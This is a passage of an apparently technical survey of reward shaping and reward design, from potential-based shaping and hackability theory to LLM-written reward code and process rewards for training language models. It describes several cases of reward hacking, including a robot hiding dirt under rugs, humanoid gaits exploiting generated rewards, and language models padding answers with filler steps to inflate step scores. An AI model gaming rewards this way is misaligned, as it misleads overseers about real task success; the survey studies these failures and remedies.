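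In the paper's second experiment, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, worked on the same problem for an hour. They chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a bonus if their agent was among the ten best. The plain score would have worked as a reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants shaped it.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it also achieved the best possible score. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts' rewards passed, but only 47% did with food and water as far apart as possible.

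Overfitting was common too. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

The participants' comments help to explain the invalid rewards. 83% graded the four states from best to worst and used the grades as rewards. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These grades seem reasonable as a ranking, but as rewards they give the agent 0.3 on every step that it stands at the water, hungry and drinking.

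Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in this participant's grid. A successful trip takes nine hungry steps, about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and nine steps back, hungry and thirsty for most of the way. That earns roughly 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On about 61% of trips, the agent would become thirsty before reaching the food. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step, so the best policy is to stay there and drink forever.

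Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. The study used a single small task, so the percentages may not apply to other problems. The same mistake can occur wherever a designer uses rewards to rate behaviour, because the agent tries to maximise the total reward it accumulates.

Fitting a reward to one learner can be reasonable, and Singh and colleagues did it deliberately to suit limited agents. But if a researcher reuses the fitted reward to compare algorithms, the algorithm it was tuned for has an advantage unrelated to how well it learns.

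### How much a small term can cost

A cautious designer might keep the shaping term F small, which limits how much it can change a policy's return. If F always lies between −ε and ε, its discounted total lies between −ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ) for every policy, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Let p be an optimal policy for R and q an optimal policy for R + F. Write J_R and J_F for a policy's expected return from R alone and from F alone. Because q is at least as good as p under the sum,

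J_R(q) + J_F(q) ≥ J_R(p) + J_F(p)

Rearranging gives the task return that the agent loses by following q:

J_R(p) − J_R(q) ≤ J_F(q) − J_F(p) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the only task reward is a single 1 at the goal, the agent can lose at most 1, so a limit of 2 doesn't rule out any possible loss.

Even a small bonus at each step can change which policy is best. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away and gives a reward of 1, after which the attempt ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37 at the start. A bonus of 0.01 per step for standing still adds up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the best policy is never to set off. A bonus of 0.004 is also enough, since it adds up to 0.4. A potential-based term of any size leaves the best policy unchanged, if its designer follows the rules for discounting and final states. Whether the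 agent can keep collecting a term matters much more than how large the term is at each step.

*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) proves a similar result for penalties. If the penalty per step lies between 0 and C and its weight is β, the loss is at most βC/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 disappears because the penalty has only one sign. The paper also shows that if the best action in every state beats the others by more than βC/(1 − γ), it remains the best.

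The condition is very strict for long tasks. In the 20-step lock with γ = 0.99, the two buttons differ in value by only about 0.008 at the start, so the condition is met only by penalties below about 0.00008 per press. It is sufficient but not necessary, because if errors only send the agent back to the start, a penalty of any size leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer can apply the condition only if they know the gap in value between actions.

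Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a modest reward for a necessary step can make the worst policy optimal. Their example has three states: a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent rarely gets from the waiting state to the stepping stone. Once there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which returns it to the waiting state. Performance is the average reward per step, without discounting.

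Let M be 20, and suppose the agent leaves the waiting state once in 100 tries. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to stay on the stepping stone, which earns −1 per step. If the designer changes the stepping stone's reward from −1 to 1, a twentieth of the goal's, staying there earns 1 per step while a full round earns only 21/102 ≈ 0.21 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Any reward above about 0.2 has the same effect.

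The stepping stone has a high value, V\*, because the goal comes next. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers rewards that mix the true reward with V\*, as the experts did when they graded states. Using V\* as a potential would do no harm, because the agent would earn nothing extra by staying on the stepping stone. The damage also requires an environment where the agent can stay on the stepping stone and the goal is hard to reach again.

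### Hackable pairs of rewards

The bounds above compare optimal policies, but an agent in training passes through many policies that are not optimal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore look at every comparison between two policies. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are policies p and q such that

J₁(p) < J₁(q) and J₂(p) > J₂(q)

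so that moving from one policy to the other looks like an improvement under one reward and is a loss under the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The definition allows one reward to be indifferent where the other has a preference.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher proxy reward never means fewer rooms cleaned in total. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values more.

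That robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. If the agent may instead choose its actions with any probabilities, almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable pair must then either rank all policies identically or include a reward that is constant across all policies.

The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose at random between two policies at the start of an attempt. Suppose two rewards have the same best policy and the same worst policy, but a third policy lies 60% of the way from worst to best under the first reward and 70% under the second. If the agent follows the best policy with probability 0.65 and the worst otherwise, this mixture lies 65% of the way up under both rewards. It is therefore better than the third policy under the first reward and worse under the second. The two rewards rank all policies and mixtures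 the same way only if every policy lies at the same point on both scales.

Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these sets still contain small random variations in every direction. With a finite list of policies, unhackable pairs that differ usually exist, as in the cleaning robot example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted) all lie on one line. This is because any reward then ranks the policies in one order along the line, in the reverse order, or all equally.

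Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. This preserves the order of all policies, good and bad, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also notes. Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that any shaping term that doesn't preserve this order either makes a hackable pair with the task reward or makes all policies equally good.

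Multiplying the reward by a positive number also keeps the order. So does moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For example, if an action leads to two states equally often, a designer can add 1 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 1 from the reward for reaching the other.

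Hackability is a much weaker charge than it sounds. In the corridor from the 1999 discussion, a bonus of 3 per forward step leaves finishing optimal if the last step has a task reward of 50. The pair is hackable all the same. From position 3, the agent could go back and forth four times before it finishes, or walk all the way back to position 0 and return once:

| Detour before finishing | Task reward only | With the bonus of 3 |
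|---|---|---|
| Back and forth four times | 38.4 | 52.71 |
| To position 0 and back | 41.2 | 52.69 |

The bonus reverses the order of two bad policies that a well-trained agent would not use. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to what a designer would measure. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the proxy's optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy already finishes some of the time, the corridor's bonus is hackable with a final reward of 20 but not with 50.

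Shaping that preserves the order of policies also preserves any fault in the task reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a test in which a robot had to carry four piles of dirt to a bin, but its reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt. Osei added a potential based on distance, so that shaping would not introduce a second error. The trained agent covered two piles with rugs and delivered none. It scored 23 of 24 possible points on the sensor and none on the real task.

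### When the added term is a requirement

Osei's remedy was to penalise the agent for covering dirt and for still carrying it at the end. The new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four piles. It also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty. But the penalty was certainly meant to change the optimal policy, so potential-based shaping would have been unsuitable because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

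Wu and colleagues argue that whether a designer should want to preserve the original policy depends on whether the added term is guidance or a further requirement. In their smallest example, one action has a task reward of 1 and a penalty of about 1.39, and the other has neither. When the penalty's weight is below about 0.72, the agent takes the reward. Above that, it gives up the reward to avoid the penalty. If the penalty stands for something like damage to the room, giving up the reward is the correct result. As the weight grows without limit, the agent minimises the total penalty and uses the task reward only to break ties.

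Their experiment, however, used a term that guided the agent. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a penalty that grew with its distance from a target. After two million steps, agents with a penalty weight of 0.01 succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 90.5% for agents without the penalty, in three runs each. Wu and colleagues' bound does not guarantee a small loss here. The penalty can approach 6.91 before weighting, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.0691/0.01 ≈ 6.9, several times the value of reaching the goal.

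The source of the improvement is also uncertain. Even at the target, the formula gives a penalty of 2.76, so the agent loses at least 0.028 per step wherever it stands. Koenig and Simmons showed that a constant penalty like this makes exploration more systematic, and it also rewards finishing early. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet compared their penalty with simpler alternatives.

A requirement belongs in the task reward because the designer will judge the trained agent by it. For this reason, the humanoid robot's baseline reward included smooth movement and safe joint limits. If these had counted only as shaping, a safer gait would have looked like a distortion in an evaluation of running speed alone. Combining requirements and shaping terms in one weighted sum makes them hard to tell apart, so a designer who lowers a weight to improve the score may be removing unneeded help or dropping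 a safety condition.

### Which goal a trained network learns

Policy invariance applies to a fixed task. It does not determine how a neural network will behave in situations that were absent from training, where policies that performed equally well in training can differ.

Researchers named this problem *goal misgeneralisation* in 2022. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, define it as when a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as desired. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) retell the standard example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

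The task reward in that experiment was correct, and there was no shaping term. Adding a potential that rises towards the right would speed up training without changing the optimal policies, so "run right" and "find the coin" would both remain optimal in training. However, a signal about position could plausibly make the network more likely to learn "run right".

Agents can also come to overvalue a means to a goal without any bonus for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a task in which a mouse collects keys to open chests but is never rewarded in training for the keys themselves. In the test mazes, the mouse could reach at most three chests, so the paper treats collecting more than three keys as a sign that the agent overvalued them. Language models show a similar tendency. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language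 Model Agents* (2026), they reliably used a key to unlock a door on the way to a goal, but a key also influenced their route when there was no door.

The closest experimental evidence about shaping comes from agents trained on one goal after another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents to reach a second object. Afterwards, they placed the agents in mazes with two objects, including unfamiliar ones, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

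Agents chose fairly consistently, with a single score per object predicting which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents were still attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned much less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

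This suggests a risk for shaping terms that fade out. An agent might earn rewards for collecting keys early in training and only for reaching the final goal later. The later reward would be correct, but the network might still assign value to keys. The comparison is loose, because Brown and Young's first stage had a complete goal of its own, whereas a shaping term normally accompanies the task reward from the start.

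*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) varied the reward schedule. In a cross-shaped maze, agents that began with a sparse reward and later received a dense one reached goals, including goals in unseen positions, in fewer steps than agents with other schedules. The test measured how quickly agents arrived, so it cannot distinguish an agent that finds routes better from one that has a different goal.

None of these experiments changes only the shaping term and then measures which goal the agent pursues. A direct test could train two groups of agents on the same task with keys and doors, giving only one group a shaping potential that rises with each key collected. Once both groups behaved optimally in training, the researcher would put them in mazes where the keys open nothing and count how many keys each group collects.

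## Reward code written and revised by language models (from 2023)

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and changed the reward. Since 2023 researchers have used language models to carry out this cycle. A language model writes the reward as a short program, so it can add or remove whole terms, whereas the gradient-based outer loops only adjust the numbers in a formula that someone chose beforehand.

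### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots, and most later systems build on their design. The loop has five steps:

1. The program gives the model a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. It adds the part of the simulator's code that computes what the robot observes.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Each returns the total reward and the value of every term in it.
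3. A PPO agent trains once on each function.
4. A separate task score, which comes with the benchmark, picks the best of the 16. For the humanoid this is its forward speed. For most of the tasks with robot hands it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The program sends the winning function back to the model, along with the values that its terms and the task score took during training. The model writes 16 new versions, and the loop returns to step 3.

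After five rounds, the loop returns the function with the highest score from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the process five times per task, producing up to 400 reward functions for each. Some of the functions did not run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.

The agent trains only on the generated reward, so in Bahrpeyma's scheme the method replaces the task reward rather than adding to it. The task score serves only to select the best generated reward. This is Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem, with programs as the candidate reward functions.

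### One revision of the humanoid's reward

In the second round of one run, the best reward for the humanoid was e^v + e^h, where v is the forward speed and h the height of the torso. The training record showed that the speed term had grown enormously while the height term had hardly moved. The model concluded that the height term had little influence. It rescaled both terms and added a penalty for effort, where a is the size of the robot's action:

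| Term | Second round | Value during training | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | e^v | from 1 to about 204 | e^(v/5) |
| Height | e^h | about 3.3 throughout | e^(h/10) |
| Effort | none | none | −e^(a/5) |

Before the change, one more unit of speed at a speed of 5 was worth about 255 points. Afterward, it was worth 0.6. Relative to speed, a small gain in height counted for about nine times as much as before. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, but each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be luck.

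The model could make this change only because its feedback listed each reward term separately. When Ma and colleagues gave it only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on tasks with many state variables. Two rounds of 16 reward functions, with revision between rounds, also did better than 32 functions written without revision.

### Comparison with rewards written by people

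The full test covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. Each task came with a reward written by hand by the researchers who designed the task. The PPO settings had been tuned for those rewards, which put the generated ones at a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward.

The generated rewards did at least as well as the human ones on all nine general robot tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. Ma and colleagues describe this result, 24 of 29 tasks or 83%, as outperforming human experts, although the count appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52% on a scale where the human reward counts as 1 and training directly on the task score counts as 0. They capped each task's score at 3 before averaging because a few results were extreme, such as 11.98 for a generated reward for opening a cabinet.

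### Feedback from people and from recorded attempts

Training statistics do not show how a robot moves. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the statistics with comments from a person who watched the humanoid. The person reported that one version moved in a "duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso. The model increased the reward for an upright torso and penalised a low one, and the next version hopped on one foot. The model then penalised uneven use of the legs but dropped the penalty for a low torso, so the person had to ask the model to restore it.

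Both gaits collected rewards that the model had written to produce running, so they are small documented cases of reward hacking. Twenty people later compared videos of the final robot, which was trained with human comments, and the robot with the best task score. A large majority preferred the final robot, even though it ran a little slower.

Text2Reward, another system from 2023, writes reward code from a user's description and the environment's code, then revises it using human feedback, according to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025). A person can notice a duck walk that wouldn't show up in a speed measurement, but someone has to watch the agent after every revision, which limits the number of rounds.

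Auto MC-Reward (2024), built for Minecraft, gets its feedback from recorded attempts. One component writes the reward function, a second checks and corrects it, and a third analyses the agent's attempts for causes of failure and passes its findings to the first. The system can therefore explain a failure without human help, if the cause appears in the recording.

Cardenoso and Caarls go further with LEARN-Opt, in which language models also invent the task score, working only from a written description of the system and its goal. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's with less prior knowledge. They also found that the average generated reward fails, so a user needs several complete runs to find a good one. Even with better code, a model that misunderstands the task can build the same mistake into both the reward and the score, and the loop has nothing else to compare them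 with.

### Revising one term at a time

Eureka's model rewrites the whole function in every round, so useful terms can disappear, as the penalty for a low torso did. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of separate terms, called modules, and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. Each module has a name, a description and code. The language model can add or delete a module, change its code, or replace both the description and the code. If all the new versions score clearly below the best result so far, the program returns to the previous pool.

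The weights come partly from the language model's judgement and partly from measurement. The program computes how closely each module's value followed the task score during training, allowing for a delay between them. This correlation is imperfect evidence that a module helps, since its value can rise with the score without causing the improvement. The program also gives rarely used modules an extra chance of selection.

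Liu and colleagues compared MLREF on 17 tasks with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which searches a branching tree of reward functions. Each method had about 80 training runs per task for its search, and all used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score, 7 tasks | 2.135 | 2.625 | 3.288 |
| Average success rate, 10 manipulation tasks | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 |
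| Tasks with the best mean result, out of 17 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

MLREF's averages are 25.2% and 6.6% above those of the best rival, but Eureka has the best result on more tasks. MLREF's lead in manipulation also depends on the kettle task, where Eureka did badly. Without that task, Eureka would be slightly ahead, at 0.688 to 0.686. The first row uses the same scale as the 2023 study but evidently without its limit of 3 per task, since the average exceeds 3. A task with a weak human reward can therefore dominate the average, and MLREF's most striking gain was on the cabinet task, where its success rate was 0.997 against RF-Agent's 0.701.

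The evidence is better for the claim that the pool makes the search steadier. On a task where two robot hands catch an object side by side, Eureka started well and then got sharply worse in later rounds, while MLREF kept improving. Across three tasks, removing the pool cut the average result to 73.2% of the full system's. Removing the measured weights cut it to 63.9%, and removing the model's analysis of the task and earlier results cut it to 53.3%.

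Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o hurt performance more than any of these changes, leaving 40.9%. The language model's quality evidently matters a great deal, so 2023 results probably understate what current models can do in the same loop.

### Where distortion enters the loop

Each generated reward stays fixed while its agent trains, so the agent faces a well-defined problem. It may be the wrong problem, for example because the reward code has a bug.

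Ma and colleagues print such a case, apparently without noticing it. A robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the first reward was e^(−20d), where d is the error in orientation. The model decided to add a penalty for spinning the object too fast. With ω for the speed of rotation, the new version subtracted

e^(−10(ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise

This formula penalises speeds just above 5 and almost ignores higher ones. The penalty is about 0.90 at a speed of 5.01 and about 0.00005 at a speed of 6. The model described the term as a deterrent to fast spinning, but an object that spins very fast escapes the penalty. The task score nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so the loop ranked the new version higher. The faulty term may have been harmless, or even useful by accident, but a score for the whole function cannot show which.

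The loop usually discards a term that seriously damages performance, because the term lowers the task score, but faults that the score does not measure can survive every round. According to its description, the kettle task is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The score records a success when the spout comes within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water moves. By this measure, Eureka, starting from the human reward, raised the success rate from 11% to 91% in one revision, and RF-Agent later reached 100%.

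Luck also affects which reward function wins. One run of Eureka compares 80 functions, with a single training run for each. If all 80 were equally good, the top scorer would still appear better than it is by about 2.4 standard deviations of one run. Ma and colleagues trained new agents on the winner, which corrects the estimate of how well it performs but doesn't correct the choice if another function was better. For example, if two rewards have true success rates of 60% and 50%, and luck moves each run by about 15 percentage points, the worse reward would win about one comparison in three with one run each, and about one in seven with five runs each.

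Liu and colleagues saw signs of this problem when reduced versions of MLREF often chose rewards that did well during the search but poorly in the final test. The full system's choices held up on all three tasks in that comparison. The search runs lasted 3,000 rounds of training and the final runs 20,000, so a reward could also be chosen because it helps early in training, even if it causes trouble later.

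Eureka's evaluation scores each agent by the best of ten checkpoints taken during training. This could hide a decline in task performance, because an agent that first learns the task and then learns to exploit its reward would keep its peak score.

### Progress as a reward and as a potential

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a decline of this kind. In this system, GPT-4o divides a robot's task into subtasks and writes two functions. One identifies the robot's current subtask from the state, and the other, Φ(s), measures its progress through the whole task. The program calls the language model once, before training, so both functions stay fixed.

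Zhang and colleagues tried two uses of the progress function. In one, the agent received Φ(s) itself as a reward at every step. Its success rate rose and then fell, while its total reward kept increasing. They attribute this to attempts that fail but still earn a high reward. This is plausible because, with γ = 0.99, a robot that stops at a progress of 0.9 and waits there forever earns 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so it may gain little by finishing.

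In the main version, the agent received γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and a bonus for success. Waiting where Φ = 0.9 then gives a shaping reward of −0.009 per step. Training was stable, and the success rate came close to 100% on two long tasks, lifting a peg upright and taking an object out of a hole. The comparison methods, including rewards from Text2Reward, stayed below 15% on both tasks. The generated function thus worked well as a potential, although it had performed badly when used directly as the reward.

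The paper's proof of policy invariance repeats the 1999 Bellman argument, but its formula omits the requirement that final states have a potential of 0. Its second theorem restates Wiewiora's equivalence, which does not guarantee that a generated progress function will speed up learning.

### What wrong scores can and cannot do

A language model can also supply the potential directly, by rating the current state during training. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a language model lists subgoals and then rates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The subgoal is part of the state, and the potential is the rating multiplied by a constant. By the telescoping argument, wrong ratings then cannot change which policy is best, provided that the task never ends.

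They checked the result on a task with three states in a row and γ = 0.9. Moving forward twice leads to the final state, and the second step gives a reward of 1. The other action costs 0.1 and returns the agent to the start. The best policy is always to move forward, which is worth 0.9 from the start:

| Potential | Best value from the start, with shaping | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.90 | Forward, forward |
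| 1 everywhere | 0.71 | Forward, forward |
| Reversed signs | 1.40 | Forward, forward |
| Misleading, up to 20 times the task reward | −5.05 | Forward, forward |

The second row shows a gap in the check. A constant potential of 1 should lower the value by exactly 1, to −0.1. The value is 0.71 because the final state keeps its potential, which leaves 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 uncancelled. This did no harm in the four tests, but a final potential of −2 would have made finishing worse than moving between the first two states forever. Finishing would be worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72 and moving forever about −0.47, ignoring the starting potential, which affects all policies equally.

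Ratings between 0 and 1 cannot produce a negative potential, but they could still make an agent choose the wrong exit, as in Grześ's examples, if the language model rated that exit highly and the program did not reset the exit's potential to 0.

The shaping term has a similar problem when the subgoal changes, because it measures the potential at both ends of a step against the old subgoal. When the agent picks up a key and the plan moves on to the door, the agent gains the potential for having the key, but the next step subtracts its potential for the door. If these potentials are 1 and 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, then 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 is left over, and completing the subgoal earns a small reward of its own. Under the pairing rule for changing potentials, the program should measure the new state's potential against the new subgoal.

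Hounwanou and colleagues stress a limitation of their own work, which is that bad ratings can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering the agent away from the parts of the task it needs to explore.

The paper's only training experiment doesn't show how large this drawback is, because it ran without the shaping. Rating every step with a 14-billion-parameter model on a CPU would have taken weeks. The experiment tested only the subgoals, in a small grid with a key and a door. Agents with the language model's plan succeeded in 9.3% of attempts and plain PPO agents in 28.1%, but each method had only three runs and too little training. The plans used different wording from the program that checked whether a subgoal was complete, so no agent with a plan advanced past its first subgoal.

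### Comparing two states instead of rating one

How much a potential helps depends on how well it ranks states, and language models seem to be better at comparing two situations than at placing one on a scale. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, without special training, on household tasks and simple science experiments that an agent carries out through text. Shown two partly completed attempts, the models picked the one that was further along in 92.5% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly placed a single attempt on a list of milestones 74.7% of the time, but that task has more possible answers, so guessing would give 15% to 20%.

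In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko build a potential from comparisons of images. A small vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, sees two camera images and a description of the goal and decides which image is closer to it. A separate network then learns a number r for each image, such that the probability of preferring image A to image B is

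e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The potential is 0.9/(1 + e^(−r)), which lies between 0 and 0.9, except in final states, where it is 0. When the agent reaches the goal, shaping therefore subtracts at most 0.9 from its reward. With a task reward of 1, the last step still earns at least 0.1, so the agent has an immediate incentive to finish.

An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, used the same kind of comparisons to learn the reward itself, so a systematic mistake by the vision-language model changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Müller and Kudenko argue that a mistake in a potential only reduces the gain in learning speed, which lets them use a smaller and cheaper model. They report faster learning in two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, and relate the size of the gain to the accuracy of the comparisons.

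The guarantee is less certain than it seems from the argument, because the potential keeps changing as new comparisons arrive. The program then recomputes the shaping rewards in its stored experience, so Bahrpeyma's doubt about stored rewards applies here however accurate the comparisons are, since the guarantee fails if a program updates only one of the two potentials in a step.

Zhao and colleagues give up the guarantee on purpose. They turn the milestones into a potential Φ that runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at its completion, and add γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward for each step. But when they add up these rewards, they discount them by γρ instead of γ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. For any ρ below 1, the intermediate potentials no longer cancel, and an agent earns more by making progress early.

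As an extreme example, let γ be 1 and ρ be 0.5, and compare two attempts of four steps. The first reaches a potential of 0.8 immediately, stays there and fails, so its total is 0.8. The second shows no progress until the last step, when it completes the task and gains a potential of 1 and a task reward of 1. Its total is 0.5³ × 2 = 0.25, so the failed attempt scores higher. With ρ = 1, the totals would be 0.8 and 2.

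In every configuration that Zhao and colleagues tested, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained only on the final outcome. Early progress probably correlated with success in these tasks. But the language model's estimate of progress has become part of the objective, so an error in placing an attempt among the milestones can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

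## Intermediate rewards in the training of language models (from 2023)

Language models face the exploration problem again when they learn to solve long tasks. A model may write pages of mathematics, or make dozens of calls to a search engine and other tools, before a program checks the result and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and an action is the next token or, more coarsely, the next step of the argument. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, only 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2% of its answers earn a reward of 1.

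Rewarding only the final answer limits what a model can learn under GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, the answer's *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of every token in it. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With 16 answers at a success rate of 1.2%, this happens 83% of the time. When one answer succeeds, the others all get the same negative advantage, even one whose only mistake was in the last line.

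Process rewards address both problems by scoring the individual steps of an answer. The model can then learn even from a wrong answer, and the answer's good steps can receive higher rewards than its bad ones.

### Training a model to score steps

The scores usually come from a second language model, called a process reward model. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025; not the HuRL team) trained the one in *Stop Summation* on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps of mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect. They replaced the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with one that outputs a score, trained that layer alone, and then trained the whole network.

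Human labels are expensive, so *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses automatically generated labels for each step. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question. It then wrote eight continuations from the end of each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right final answer.

This labeling method is lenient because one success among eight continuations is enough for a good label. If only a quarter of continuations from some point succeed, a sample of eight will include at least one success 90% of the time. The label therefore records whether the model can still reach the correct answer, not whether the step helped. A sentence that repeats something true doesn't change the chance of reaching that answer, so it will usually get a good label.

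Another system, PRIME, needs no step labels. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PRIME trains its scorer using only whether final answers are correct, and keeps updating it while the language model learns. The updates make it harder for the model to keep exploiting the same mistake in the scorer.

Step scorers first proved useful for choosing among finished answers. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model giving a single answer per problem solved 42.4% of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Taking the most common of 1,024 answers raised this to 57.4%, and taking the one that the step scorer rated highest raised it to 62.6%. This advantage may not last as models improve. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that external step scorers gave little or no benefit to two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and sometimes did worse than a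 majority vote. Choosing among answers also leaves the language model unchanged, so the model can learn what the scorer gets wrong only if the scorer is used in training.

### Padding

The simplest way to train with a step scorer is to add the sum of the step scores to the reward. If every step scores 0.9, a five-step answer gets 4.5 from its steps and a ten-step answer gets 9, so a model can raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. A long wrong answer can even get a higher reward than a short correct one. Gao and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of 5. At 0.9 per step, a correct answer in five steps would get 9.5 in total, and a wrong one in eleven steps would get 9.9.

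Their models did learn to pad. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, one model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. It then added steps containing only a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12, but even they raised the total, which reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from every score and cuts off anything above zero, so a good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something. *Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step, with no payment for the last step. The table compares them with the plain sum and with potential-based shaping, where the potential is the latest score and returns to 0 at the end:

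| Rule | Five steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.5 | 9 | 8 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Potential | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but does not preserve the optimal policy. Starting from any step before the last, its rewards add up to that step's score. In the terms of Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan's extension, Delta uses minus the score as a potential over states and actions, but the program never adds this potential back, so training still favors steps with high scores. This preference is how the scorer's information reaches the model. A wrong score does limited damage because a step can gain at most 1, while a correct answer earns 5.

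The main comparison trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on MATH:

| Training reward | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Plus a learned score for the whole answer | 30.57 |
| Plus the sum of step scores | 11.16 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

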